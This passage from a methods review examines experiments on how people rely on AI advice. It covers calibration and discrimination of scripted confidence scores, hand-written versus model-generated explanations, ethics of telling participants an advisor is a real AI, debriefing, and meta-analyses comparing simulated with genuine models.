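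A script might have 20 trials with two possible answers. The advisor shows 90% confidence on ten trials and is right on nine of them. It shows 60% confidence on the other ten and is right on six. Its accuracy is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%, and its ECE is 0. Pairing each of the 15 right recommendations with each of the five wrong ones gives 75 pairs. The right recommendation has the higher confidence score in 36 pairs (9 × 4), and the scores are tied in 33 (9 × 1 + 6 × 4). Ties count as half, so discrimination is (36 + 16.5) ÷ 75, or 0.70.

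If the displayed scores rise from 90% to 95% and from 60% to 85% while the advice stays the same, the ECE becomes 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.15. Discrimination stays at 0.70 because the order of the scores is the same.

The final script shows 90% confidence on all 15 right recommendations and 60% on all five wrong ones. Discrimination rises to 1.0, and anyone who gets feedback will soon notice that the 60% recommendations are always wrong. The ECE is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.60, or 0.225, so calibration is worse than in the overconfident script.

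Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time on every kind of trial, believes the scores, and accepts the advice only when its score is above 70%.

| Scores shown | ECE | Discrimination | Over-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every trial | 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 75% |
| 90% and 60%, calibrated | 0 | 0.70 | 44% | 80% |
| 95% and 85%, in the same order | 0.15 | 0.70 | 100% | 75% |
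| 90% if right, 60% if wrong | 0.225 | 1.00 | 30% | 92.5% |

The advice is the same in every row. The first two scripts are both perfectly calibrated, but over-reliance is 100% with one and 44% with the other, so a paper that describes its scores only as "calibrated" omits important information. The 30% in the last row comes entirely from the participant's own mistakes.

No sensible model would behave like the last script, because with two possible answers, a model that is usually wrong at some score would be more accurate if it gave the other answer at that score. If at least half the advice is right at every score and overall accuracy is 75%, discrimination can't exceed 0.83. Experimenters who assign scores by hand and give right advice high numbers, as the design students tended to, can easily exceed that limit without noticing.

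Perfect calibration in a short session is also unusual. A real model that is perfectly calibrated in the long run has only about a 10% chance of getting exactly nine of ten trials right at 90% confidence and six of ten at 60%. Its ECE over such a session would average about 0.095. An ECE calculated from 20 trials therefore describes the script participants saw, but is weak evidence about the model behind it.

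Experimenters can also generate scores at random with a chosen discrimination. Li and Steyvers did this on the log-odds scale, where 50% is 0 and 90% is about 2.2, by drawing the scores for right and wrong advice from two normal distributions with the same standard deviation. If the means are d standard deviations apart, discrimination is Φ(d ÷ √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d of 1 gives a discrimination of 0.76, and a d of about 3.3 gives 0.99.

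### Experiments with scripted scores

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot were right on about 26%.

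On eight puzzles the confidence label matched the accuracy of the advice, high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven puzzles the label was reversed. The researchers call these two kinds of trial calibrated and miscalibrated. The other five puzzles had a medium label, to make the system more believable.

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
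| Right at first, wrong after wrong advice | 12% | 32% |
| Wrong at first, still wrong after correct advice | 35% | 86% |

(The last two rows treat the paper's measures of automation bias, 0.14 and 0.46, and conservatism bias, 0.54 and 6.29, as plain odds and convert them to percentages.)

These effects are large, but the experiment applies calibration to single trials, although the term normally describes a whole set of scores. Discrimination is 1.0 among the eight matching trials and 0 among the seven reversed ones. If right and wrong advice were spread roughly evenly over the labels, discrimination across all 20 puzzles was about 0.53, so the labels carried almost no information overall. The experiment compares puzzles where believing the label helps with puzzles where it harms. It shows that people follow confidence labels, but not how they would do with an overconfident advisor whose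 scores still put most right advice above most wrong advice.

Participants also rated the advice as slightly more useful on the calibrated trials (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch on the other trials. The puzzles could also explain the difference, because everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, which the researchers list as a limitation.

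In an earlier experiment, reported in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied the AI's average confidence. They had 126 people decide whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The scripted AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants did ten practice photographs without feedback, then 30 more.

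People adopted the advice 40% of the time when the AI was underconfident, 57% when its average confidence matched its accuracy, and 70% when it was overconfident. Their accuracy improved by 6.5, 11.9 and 7.2 points, respectively. Only about a quarter of the people with an overconfident or underconfident AI recognised it as such.

However, matching average confidence to accuracy is a weak form of calibration. An advisor with seven right answers at 64% confidence and three wrong ones at 84% also has 70% accuracy and 70% average confidence, but its discrimination is 0. A study that sets only the average confidence should also report discrimination.

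In a second experiment, also with 126 people, the researchers told participants how the AI's confidence compared with its accuracy and gave feedback during practice. About three quarters now recognised the problem. Adoption of the overconfident AI's advice fell from 70% to 46%, but people also rejected more correct advice. The gain in accuracy (8.0 points) was not significantly different from before.

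People can do better if they get feedback for longer. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched an animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's judgment of which colour was most common and its confidence score. They had to say whether the AI was right, and they got feedback after each of the 50 trials. The colours were equally common, so only the score could help. The AI was right half the time, and the researchers kept the scores for right and wrong advice equally far apart in all four groups.

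| Scores | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high meant wrong | 42% | 69% |

Overconfidence hardly mattered in the end, because participants learned the score above which advice was usually right. Reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44% of that group never learned to use them, compared with under 15% of each other group. But the scores were so informative that an ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time. Learning would probably be slower with a discrimination of 0.70, where a high score often accompanies wrong advice.

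The 2025 paper by the same researchers varied discrimination directly. In its experiment, 110 people judged which of four colours was most common, first alone and then with an AI's answer and confidence score. They did 100 trials with feedback.

| AI's accuracy | Discrimination | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
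| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Among the advisors with 66% accuracy, better discrimination raised people's performance by up to 11 points. The advisor in the last row was right less often than three of the others, but people did significantly better with it than with any of those three. A study that compares two accuracy levels and lets discrimination vary could therefore rank the advisors incorrectly.

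The highest discrimination values are unrealistic. If advice on a four-option task is at least as accurate as guessing at every confidence score, discrimination can reach at most about 0.91 for an advisor with 66% accuracy and about 0.86 for one with 55% accuracy. Scores with a discrimination of 0.76 or 0.89 are more plausible, and they led to smaller gains over uninformative scores, of two and six points respectively.

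### Confidence from a genuine model

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) used scores from a trained model in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*. They criticised earlier studies for simulating confidence, or for using a model's probabilities without measuring their calibration. In their tasks, participants predicted a person's income, credit risk or success at school from a short description.

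The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. For each case, the researchers made 100 copies with a little random noise added to the data, ran the model on all of them, and used the spread of the resulting probabilities as the model's uncertainty. They then used the correct answers to check the quality of these estimates, which they note is possible in an experiment but not in real use.

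They checked calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the true answer, coded as 0 or 1. They found low Brier scores on cases the model got right and high ones on cases it got wrong, and took this as evidence of good calibration. But with two possible answers, this pattern is almost guaranteed, because a model is right when it gives the true answer a probability above 50%, which makes the squared difference less than 0.25. A model that always gave its prediction a probability of 99% and was right 75% of the time would show the same pattern, with scores of 0.0001 on its right answers and 0.98 on its wrong ones. Testing calibration would have required comparing the probabilities with the share of right predictions at each level, as ECE does.

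The scores came from the model, so the experiment still shows how much one real system's uncertainty helps people. In the first experiment, 445 participants worked alone, with the model's prediction, or with the prediction and its uncertainty. Adding the uncertainty improved accuracy slightly (p = 0.049), by about a quarter as much as the prediction itself did, judging by the test statistics. Seven of 148 people beat the model when they saw its uncertainty, compared with two of 150 who saw only its predictions.

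A second experiment with 600 people found no significant difference between four ways of displaying the uncertainty. The researchers had expected people to do better with a full distribution than with a single number.

One would expect real scores to help only slightly, since a model's confidence is only a partial guide to its errors and participants had the same information about each case as the model. Scripted scores can produce much larger effects because the experimenter decides how much they reveal about the advisor's errors.

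### Writing a reason for wrong advice

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, and its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. An experimenter who scripts both confidence scores and explanations should therefore vary them separately.

Someone has to invent a reason for each piece of wrong advice that comes with an explanation. For example, a script might wrongly label a genuine hotel review as fake, with the explanation that it doesn't describe the room. If the review describes the room at length, a careful participant will reject the advice. The explanation could instead be that the wording resembles that of known fake reviews, which participants can't check. The advice is equally wrong in both versions, but over-reliance will probably be higher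 in the second.

Experimenters may also write better reasons for right advice than for wrong advice, because true reasons are easier to find. The explanations then work like confidence scores with high discrimination. To test for this, the experimenter can show pilot volunteers pairs of explanations without the cases, one for right advice and one for wrong, and ask which is which. If the volunteers answer correctly for 80% of pairs, they can detect many of the errors from the wording alone. If they answer correctly for only 50%, participants will have to look at the case to tell right advice from wrong.

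A visual explanation allows finer control. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, told participants that an AI sorted wavy lines into two classes. In reality, the researchers had added a peak to the lines in one class and a valley to those in the other, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap showed which part of the line had supposedly determined the AI's decision. The researchers slid the heatmap sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the added peak or valley. They also added noise to the heatmaps to make them look like the output of a real explanation method.

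The 200 participants practised with feedback on 20 lines and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more. They were right 69% of the time with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than with fully correct heatmaps, but the difference between fully correct heatmaps and 85% overlap was inconclusive. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 14 of 51 participants could describe the pattern that separated the classes.

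The researchers measured whether people understood the AI, not whether they relied on it. The AI's classifications were always correct, so the results don't show how a faulty explanation affects people when the advice is also wrong. The sliding method would work for that question too if the experimenter varied the accuracy of the advice and the explanation independently.

### What incorrect explanations do

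Baer and colleagues also summarise three experiments that gave people deliberately incorrect explanations. Morrison and colleagues found that the incorrect explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds, especially non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found the same for architectural styles, and their participants also did worse on their own afterwards. People in the tissue-image experiments similarly kept making the AI's errors. Cabitza and colleagues reported similar results with logic puzzles and inconsistent written explanations.

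Fregosi and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe two ways that incorrect explanations can harm people. An incorrect explanation may convince people that wrong advice is reliable or, if it is incoherent, make them so wary that they reject correct advice. A study of reliance should therefore pair flawed explanations with correct advice as well as wrong advice, because otherwise it can detect only the first kind of harm.

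However, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which most participants did not immediately doubt a correct decision with a flawed explanation, but tried to reconcile the two. Misleading images were often more persuasive than mistakes in the text, and combining wrong images with wrong text could mislead people further. People were more likely to question the advice when the image and text contradicted each other. An experimenter who pairs highlights with a written reason should therefore check that they agree, because an accidental contradiction will lower over-reliance.

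Participants' own confidence is a poor guide to whether an explanation helped. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered first alone, then after seeing an AI's prediction, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy.

### Hand-written reasons and a model's own

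A person who writes a reason for wrong advice starts with the wrong answer and looks for the best support. A real model's explanation of its own error can include things no person would consider relevant, such as odd words that a classifier highlights because they influenced its prediction, and these can alert the reader. That may be why highlights seemed to reduce agreement with the model's errors on the easy biographies. Hand-written reasons would leave out these oddities, and so probably make errors harder to catch.

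Real explanations don't always help people spot an AI's errors, however. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) used real datasets and found that people could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but explanations did not significantly change how well they could do so.

Language models complicate the comparison because they give fluent reasons whether or not their answers are right. The wording of those reasons can still help people judge the answers. Li and Steyvers cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which people were better at identifying correct answers when a language model's explanations conveyed its confidence well. If an experimenter writes every reason in the same assured tone, participants lose that cue.

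Asking a language model to defend an answer chosen beforehand may also remove the cue, and the explanation may be more persuasive than an honest mistake. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) supports that concern, although a deceptive system is different from one that is simply wrong.

An experimenter can test the difference directly by collecting cases that a language model gets wrong and saving its answers and reasons. One group of participants sees the saved reasons, and another sees hand-written reasons for the same wrong answers. Both groups see the same correct advice with the same explanations.

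The test works only if participants read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) started from the assumption that its participants would read every explanation in detail, but the data showed that they did not. Recording how long each explanation stays on the screen, or asking about its content after a few trials, would help separate explanations that failed to persuade from those that nobody read.

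## What participants are told and what they believe

Participants are also told something about where the advice comes from, though not everyone believes it. In the painting and sarcasm tasks, changing the stated source changed how people used identical advice.

### Four ways to describe the advisor

Suppose an experimenter has scripted the advice on 20 hotel reviews.

| Choice | Possible wording |
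|---|---|
| Claim that a real AI gives the advice | "An AI has analysed each review and will tell you whether it is fake." |
| Give no source | "Recommendation: fake" |
| Describe the advisor truthfully in general words | "We prepared a recommendation for each review before the study. Some are wrong." |
| Admit that the AI is simulated | "Imagine that an AI gives this advice. We wrote it ourselves, and it is right on 15 of the 20 reviews." |

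If the experimenter says the advice comes from a real AI, participants bring their opinions of AI to the task, and the study is often about those opinions. Someone who uses a capable chatbot every day may expect much better than 75% accuracy and follow the advice readily at first, while someone who suspects a trick may ignore it.

If participants aren't told where the advice comes from, they will guess. Some will assume it comes from an AI, and others that the experimenter wrote it. Those who suspect the experimenter may follow the advice as a hint or reject it as a trap. Reliance will probably vary more between people than if they had been told the source, for reasons the experimenter can't see.

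A general description can truthfully warn participants that some advice is wrong, but the warning may also lower their reliance on correct advice. Comparisons between conditions are still fair if every condition includes the same warning. This kind of description suits recorded answers from a real model, because the experimenter can say where they came from. A true description can still mislead. Participants in the hotel-review study by Schemmer and colleagues could reasonably have assumed that a real classifier did better than guessing, but it did not on the reviews they saw.

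Researchers who tell participants that the advisor is simulated don't have to convince them that it is a real AI. Participants who know that the advice is right on 15 of 20 reviews can treat it like a bet with known odds, which suits research on how people use accuracy figures. Disclosure is poorly suited to research on trust in AI, because participants know that a researcher chose the errors and may try to guess how they were chosen.

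The conditional information lottery, which Nicholas Bardsley proposed in 2000, is a compromise used in economics. Participants learn that some of their tasks are fictional and that only the real ones count, but not which are which. An experimenter could use this method to mix a genuine model's recorded answers with scripted ones. Participants would then have a reason to take every trial seriously, although knowing that some trials are fictional might make them warier throughout.

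### The dispute over deception

Experimental economists can rarely deceive participants. Andreas Ortmann, whom Collins quotes, wrote in 2019 that deception is "factually banned" in laboratory experimental economics. No law forbids it, but economists know they are unlikely to get a study that uses deception published.

Suspicion changes how participants behave. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, actors gave wrong answers to test whether a participant would go along with them, and participants who believed they were being deceived conformed less. People who suspect that an "AI" is wrong on purpose may also reject more of its advice. Deception can affect other studies too, because researchers share participants. Crowdworkers may complete several studies a day, and each debriefing that reveals a fake AI gives them a reason to doubt the next study, even if an economist is running it without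 deception.

According to *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, the American Psychological Association allows deception only if the study's expected value justifies it, no effective honest alternative is feasible, and researchers explain the deception afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. The usual definition of deception covers false statements but not withholding a hypothesis.

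Researchers in human-computer interaction have defended particular deceptions on similar grounds. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), the researchers told participants that all the answers and explanations they judged came from an AI, though people had written some of them. They argued that people often see AI predictions as less fair and trustworthy than human ones, so naming the true sources would have biased the comparison between explanations. That is a good reason to give every explanation the same label, but a weaker reason to make the label false, since "these explanations come from several sources" could also have been applied to all of them.

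Some evidence also suggests that ordinary deception does little harm to participants. *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research* reports that false task instructions and false feedback did not damage participants' mood or their trust in psychological researchers.

Whether deception harms later studies is less clear. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002), in *The Costs of Deception*, reviewed the psychological evidence and defended the economists' ban, because people who have been deceived become suspicious and may decide differently. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008) reports an experiment in which researchers deceived some participants, told them so, and invited everyone to a second study. Deception changed which people came back and, to a lesser extent, how they played. Davide Barrera and Brent Simpson ran a similar experiment in 2012 and found that deception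 changed what people believed about researchers but not how they behaved afterwards.

The Psychonomic Society's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* describes a study by Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) that instead compared participants' behaviour in economic tasks with their suspicion and past experience of deception. Suspicious participants behaved no differently from trusting ones, and past deception did not predict present suspicion. This is the best evidence against the ban, but people who resented being deceived may already have left the pool. The two experiments avoid that problem but deceived people only once, so they can't show how crowdworkers behave after being deceived and debriefed many times.

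### Telling participants that a 60% advisor is 85% accurate

A study that uses a real model can still deceive participants about the model's accuracy. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020, published in a journal in 2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether extra time helps people move away from an AI's advice. They had 47 crowdworkers use ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, to predict whether the student would pass or fail a class. The researchers had trained the AI, a statistical model, on the same kind of data.

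The researchers told participants at the start that the AI was 85% accurate. Participants first practised judging 15 students, seeing the right answer and the AI's prediction after each attempt. They then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction in view, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each.

| Measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stated to participants | 85% |
| Model on all its training data | 70.8% |
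| Model on its test data | 66.5% |
| Advice on the 36 main cases | 58.3% |

The researchers chose the 15 practice cases to fit the claim of 85% accuracy. The AI was presumably right on 13 of them, since no whole number out of 15 gives exactly 85%. If the researchers had drawn 15 cases at random from the training data, the AI would have been right on at least 13 only about 14% of the time.

The last figure is so low because the researchers flipped eight correct predictions to create errors that participants knew enough to catch. This left the advice right on 21 of 36 cases, down from 29 (81%).

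Participants disagreed with the AI on 48% of the flipped cases when they had 10 seconds and on 67% when they had 25. They disagreed on about 10% of the other cases, however long they had. Rastogi and colleagues treat agreement as a measure of anchoring bias, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see.

Whether people follow advice too closely depends on how accurate they think it is. In the researchers' model, a person combines the evidence about the student with the AI's prediction, and an exponent β sets the weight of the prediction. A β of 1 is appropriate and a higher β is anchoring. With two possible answers, a prediction from an advisor with accuracy a should multiply the odds in favour of its answer by a ÷ (1 − a), which is 5.7 for an accuracy of 85% and 1.4 for 58.3%. A participant who believed the researchers' claim of 85% accuracy and reasoned perfectly would multiply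 the odds by 5.7. Anyone judging that participant by the advice's true accuracy of 58.3% would calculate a β of about 5.2, because 1.4 to the power of 5.2 is roughly 5.7, and would diagnose a severe bias.

The formula for disagreements leads to the same conclusion. Unaided participants in the researchers' second experiment were right 62% of the time. If a participant with that accuracy has an advisor that is 85% accurate, the advisor will be right in 78% of their disagreements, so the participant should switch. If the advisor is 58.3% accurate, it will be right in only 46%. Following the advice was a mistake, but a reasonable one given what the researchers had said.

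Collins makes the same objection, that researchers can't study anchoring when they have given participants good reasons to trust the advice. An earlier draft, *The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025), adds that 15 practice cases could not have shown the accuracy claim to be false, since 15 is too few to tell a 70% accurate AI from an 85% accurate one.

Rastogi and colleagues defend the figure on two grounds. They wanted to induce anchoring in a short session, and they argue that such a gap is realistic when a model is used on cases unlike its training data and people's trust in it is misplaced. Real systems do fail this way, and a study of misplaced trust needs participants who have it. But their own model lost only about four points between training and test data. Most of the gap came from the claim, the choice of practice cases and the flips. Participants who trust a model because of a false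 statement are also misinformed, which is different from being biased.

The objection doesn't explain the effect of time, because every participant heard the same claim and worked under all four time limits. But more time could have this effect without reducing bias. With 25 seconds, people can learn more about the student for themselves, and a perfectly rational person would then rely less on the advice.

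The second experiment, with 479 people, repeated the claim and the practice cases, but this time the model was given only seven of the ten facts and was right on 60% of the main cases. People working alone scored 61.9%, and the four groups with advice scored between 61% and 61.9%. The advice lowered accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. People working alone were right on 61.8% of these, compared with 37.5% for a group that had the advice and the same 25 seconds. Another group that also saw the label "low" confidence was right on 43.8%, so the truthful label reduced the loss in accuracy by about a quarter.

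An experimenter could separate anchoring from misinformation by telling one group that the advice is 85% accurate and another that it is 58% accurate, then showing both groups the same cases. If the second group followed the advice as often as the first, anchoring would be a much better explanation than misinformation.

### Statements that are literally true

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore tried to avoid false statements in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). According to Collins, 202 people in their first experiment guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds. Some read that "an algorithm ran calculations based on estimates of participants from a past study", and others read that the number was the average estimate of participants in a past experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply took the average.

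In a later task, participants used a written description to estimate how attractive one person would find another. Some read that their advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from 48 people. The algorithm was again an average of people's estimates. Logg and colleagues describe this approach as a way to avoid deception, but Collins is unconvinced, because most people would expect an algorithm that judges attractiveness to do more than average other people's opinions.

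He adds that the word's meaning has changed since 2019. Few participants then would have pictured software that reads a description and forms a judgment, and it is unclear what they did picture. Today many would think of a chatbot. Repeating the experiment word for word would therefore give participants a different idea of the advisor, so a different result wouldn't show that the original was wrong. A replication should ask participants what they think the algorithm did.

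This case also shows a gap in the economists' ban on deception. *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban* points out that economists can publish studies that mislead participants without stating anything false. If the ban exists because deceived people distrust the next experimenter, it should also cover true but misleading statements, since participants who learn about the averaging may feel just as fooled.

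### Checking what participants believed

In the study by Khadpe and colleagues, the "AI" travel agent was a person typing. At the end, the researchers asked participants how they thought the system worked from a technical standpoint, which doesn't hint at a trick. Two coders read the answers and identified the same 13 people who suspected a human, mostly because the operator had made a typo or replied slowly. The paper reports this as 10.4%, which is 13 of the 125 participants the researchers had planned for. But 140 remained after they excluded the 13, so the correct share is 13 of 153, or 8.5%.

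In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three people divide points over ten rounds. The screen showed some players to the others as AI, although every player was human. The last question was whether participants had doubted that the players shown as AI were AI systems. Of the 2,227 who answered, 204 (9.2%) said yes. About 540 participants had faced only opponents labelled human, so if all the doubters came from the rest, the share among them was about 12%.

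These figures are probably too low. Blackhart, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the Adequacy of Postexperimental Inquiries in Deception Research*, found that participants often don't admit to suspicion or to knowing about a study beforehand. Offering a reward and asking by computer helped only modestly.

The effect of doubters on measured over-reliance depends on their share of the sample and on how differently they behave from believers. Suppose believers accept 60% of wrong advice and doubters accept 30%. If 10% of participants are doubters, measured over-reliance is 57%. If 40% are doubters and most do not report their doubts, it is 48%.

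Behaviour can also indicate whether participants believed the labels. In the bargaining study, human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4 in their first proposals. This gap would be hard to explain if nobody had believed the labels. A result with no gap would be harder to interpret, because people may believe a label and not care about it.

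A reasonable procedure is to wait until the last trial, since an earlier question could plant the doubt it is meant to detect, and then move from open questions to direct ones, on separate screens without a back button:

1. How did you decide whether to follow the recommendations?
2. Where do you think the recommendations came from, and how were they made?
3. Did anything about the study seem odd?
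4. How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that an AI produced the recommendations?
5. Had you read or heard anything about this study before?

Asking participants directly whether they doubted that the AI was real will prompt doubt in some who had never considered it. To estimate how many, the experimenter can ask the same questions of a group that receives a genuine model's recorded answers. If 12% of the group with scripted answers and 9% of the group with genuine answers doubt the AI, the script did not cause most of the doubt. When a study tells participants how accurate the advisor is, it should also ask them to estimate that accuracy after practice and again at the end, to check whether they accepted the figure.

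Khadpe and colleagues excluded suspicious participants, while Godazgar and colleagues kept them. Excluding them can create false differences between conditions. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups are sceptics who accept 20% of wrong advice, and the rest accept 60%. Over-reliance is then 48% in both groups. If one group's interface shows odd explanations that lead half of its sceptics to voice their suspicion, excluding those people raises that group's over-reliance to 53%. The interface then appears to increase over-reliance, although both groups accepted wrong advice equally often. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis, repeat it without the people who voiced suspicion, and report how many there were in each condition. The experimenter should decide on these analyses before collecting data.

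### Debriefing

A debriefing should state exactly what was false. Godazgar and colleagues told participants that every player was human. Participants in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* learned that an AI had generated all the feedback and that some of it was "simply deceptive". If participants received wrong advice about real topics, they should also see which recommendations were wrong and the right answers. In Vicente and Matute's tissue-image experiments, people kept making the AI's errors after its help ended, which suggests that a general statement may not be enough.

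Once participants learn about the deception, they need a real chance to withdraw their data. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, the researchers asked for consent again at that point, which is better than relying on consent given beforehand. If participants might warn future participants, the American Psychological Association's rules allow researchers to delay the explanation, but only until data collection ends.

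Participants in online studies can also miss the debriefing by closing the browser early. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* examined 42 published online studies of prosocial behaviour that had deceived participants. Only 14 mentioned a debriefing, and none reported a way to reach people who left early. About 56% of the researchers contacted replied, and all who replied confirmed that dropouts had not been debriefed.

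A "leave the study" button on every page helps only those who click it, and a message set to open when the browser closes may not appear, depending on the browser's settings. The article recommends collecting email addresses separately from the answers and sending each person a random code they can use both to take part and to withdraw their data. If a recruitment platform forbids collecting addresses, researchers can usually use the platform to message everyone who started the study.

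## How results compare with studies that use genuine models

Only one pooled analysis seems to separate experiments with simulated advisors from those with genuine models. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis converted every result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation between participants. A g of 0.5, usually called a medium effect, is a difference of 4.5 percentage points on a task where people's accuracy has a standard deviation of nine points.

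### Simulated advisors in a pool of 370 results

Vaccaro and colleagues sorted the AIs into three types, following the survey by Lai and colleagues. "Deep" models are neural networks with many layers, "shallow" models are simpler statistical models, and "Wizard of Oz" AIs were only simulated. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of AI | Results | Augmentation (against the person alone) | Synergy (against the better of the two alone) |
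|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Oz | 65 | 0.82 [0.56, 1.09] | −0.15 [−0.64, 0.35] |
| Deep model | 198 | 0.60 [0.45, 0.75] | −0.02 [−0.27, 0.24] |
| Shallow model | 107 | 0.58 [0.42, 0.75] | −0.59 [−0.85, −0.33] |

(The published table gives 198 results for both kinds of genuine model, but the two must add up to 305. The overall averages fit best if the shallow models account for 107.)

The type of AI significantly affected synergy (F(2, 103) = 3.77, p = 0.026) but not augmentation. The synergy result comes mainly from a difference between the two kinds of genuine model, so it is weak evidence that simulated and genuine advisors differ. Working back from the intervals gives deep models a synergy lead of 0.57 over shallow ones (roughly 0.21 to 0.93). Simulated advisors came out 0.13 below deep models (−0.68 to 0.42) and 0.44 above shallow ones (−0.11 to 0.99). In augmentation, they came out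 0.22 above deep models (−0.08 to 0.52). All three comparisons with simulated advisors are compatible with no difference, and the first is also compatible with a fairly large difference in either direction.

Results also varied much more between experiments than between types of AI. Based on the variances Vaccaro and colleagues report, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.63 for augmentation and 1.09 for synergy. Knowing whether the advisor was simulated therefore helps little in predicting the result of any one experiment.

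The three groups differed in other ways too. Synergy averaged 0.07 on tasks with images and −1.08 on tasks with numbers. Researchers usually choose neural networks for images and simpler models for tables of numbers, so differences between tasks may explain part of the gap between deep and shallow models.

The leading explanation for the small difference in synergy between simulated advisors and deep models is the accuracy that experimenters picked for the simulated advisors, which could account for all of it. Synergy averaged −0.54 when the AI alone beat the person alone and 0.46 when the person was better. If these averages held in every group, a synergy of −0.15 would mean that the AI was better in about 61% of the results, and −0.02 would mean 48%.

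### The same pattern without simulated advisors

In October 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents search for papers and extract the data. It included only experiments with generative AI and excluded Wizard of Oz studies. Augmentation averaged 0.53 across 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and for those synergy averaged −0.35 (−0.20 without eight outlying experiments).

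The overall pattern is the same as in the 2024 analysis, where augmentation averaged 0.64 and synergy −0.23. Removing the simulated advisors from that analysis would have changed little, because the two groups of genuine models average about 0.59 for augmentation and −0.22 for synergy when weighted by the number of results.

This agreement is weaker evidence than a matched comparison would be, because the people, tasks and models all changed between the two analyses. It is also close to an arithmetical necessity. By the formulas in the section on error placement, people with accuracy *h* who switch in a share *s* of their disagreements with an advisor of accuracy *a*, whether or not it is right, will score

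h + s(a − h).

If people are right 60% of the time and the advisor 80%, a switch rate of 0.2 gives a final accuracy of 64% and a switch rate of 0.9 gives 78%. Both results count as augmentation without synergy, because they are better than people alone but worse than the advisor alone. Studies with scripted advisors and studies with genuine models could therefore show the same pattern even if people followed the scripted advice more than four times as often.

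### No matched experiment

No published experiment seems to have given one group advice from a genuine model and another group scripted advice, with the same cases and the same accuracy. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, seven attempts to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect, five had a negative effect and six had no clear effect, but these counts combine simulated and actual AIs, so they can't replace a direct comparison.

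The closest thing to a matched comparison concerns explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. A trained language model, RoBERTa, predicted the answer for each review, with a confidence score. For some participants, an automatic method highlighted the words that had influenced the prediction. For others, one of the researchers had picked a short, convincing phrase by hand. Both groups saw the same reviews, predictions and confidence scores, so the second group had a genuine model with scripted explanations.

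Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on beer reviews (p = 0.19) or book reviews (p = 0.43). With about 100 people per group and a standard deviation of five or six points, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about two points. More people found the hand-picked explanations useful (53% against 38% for beer, and 50% against 40% for books).

The result does not rule out a difference in over-reliance. The model was right on 42 of the 50 reviews. If the hand-picked phrases had lowered accuracy by ten points on the eight reviews the model got wrong and raised it by two points on the rest, overall accuracy would have been almost unchanged.

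### How much of the gap people close

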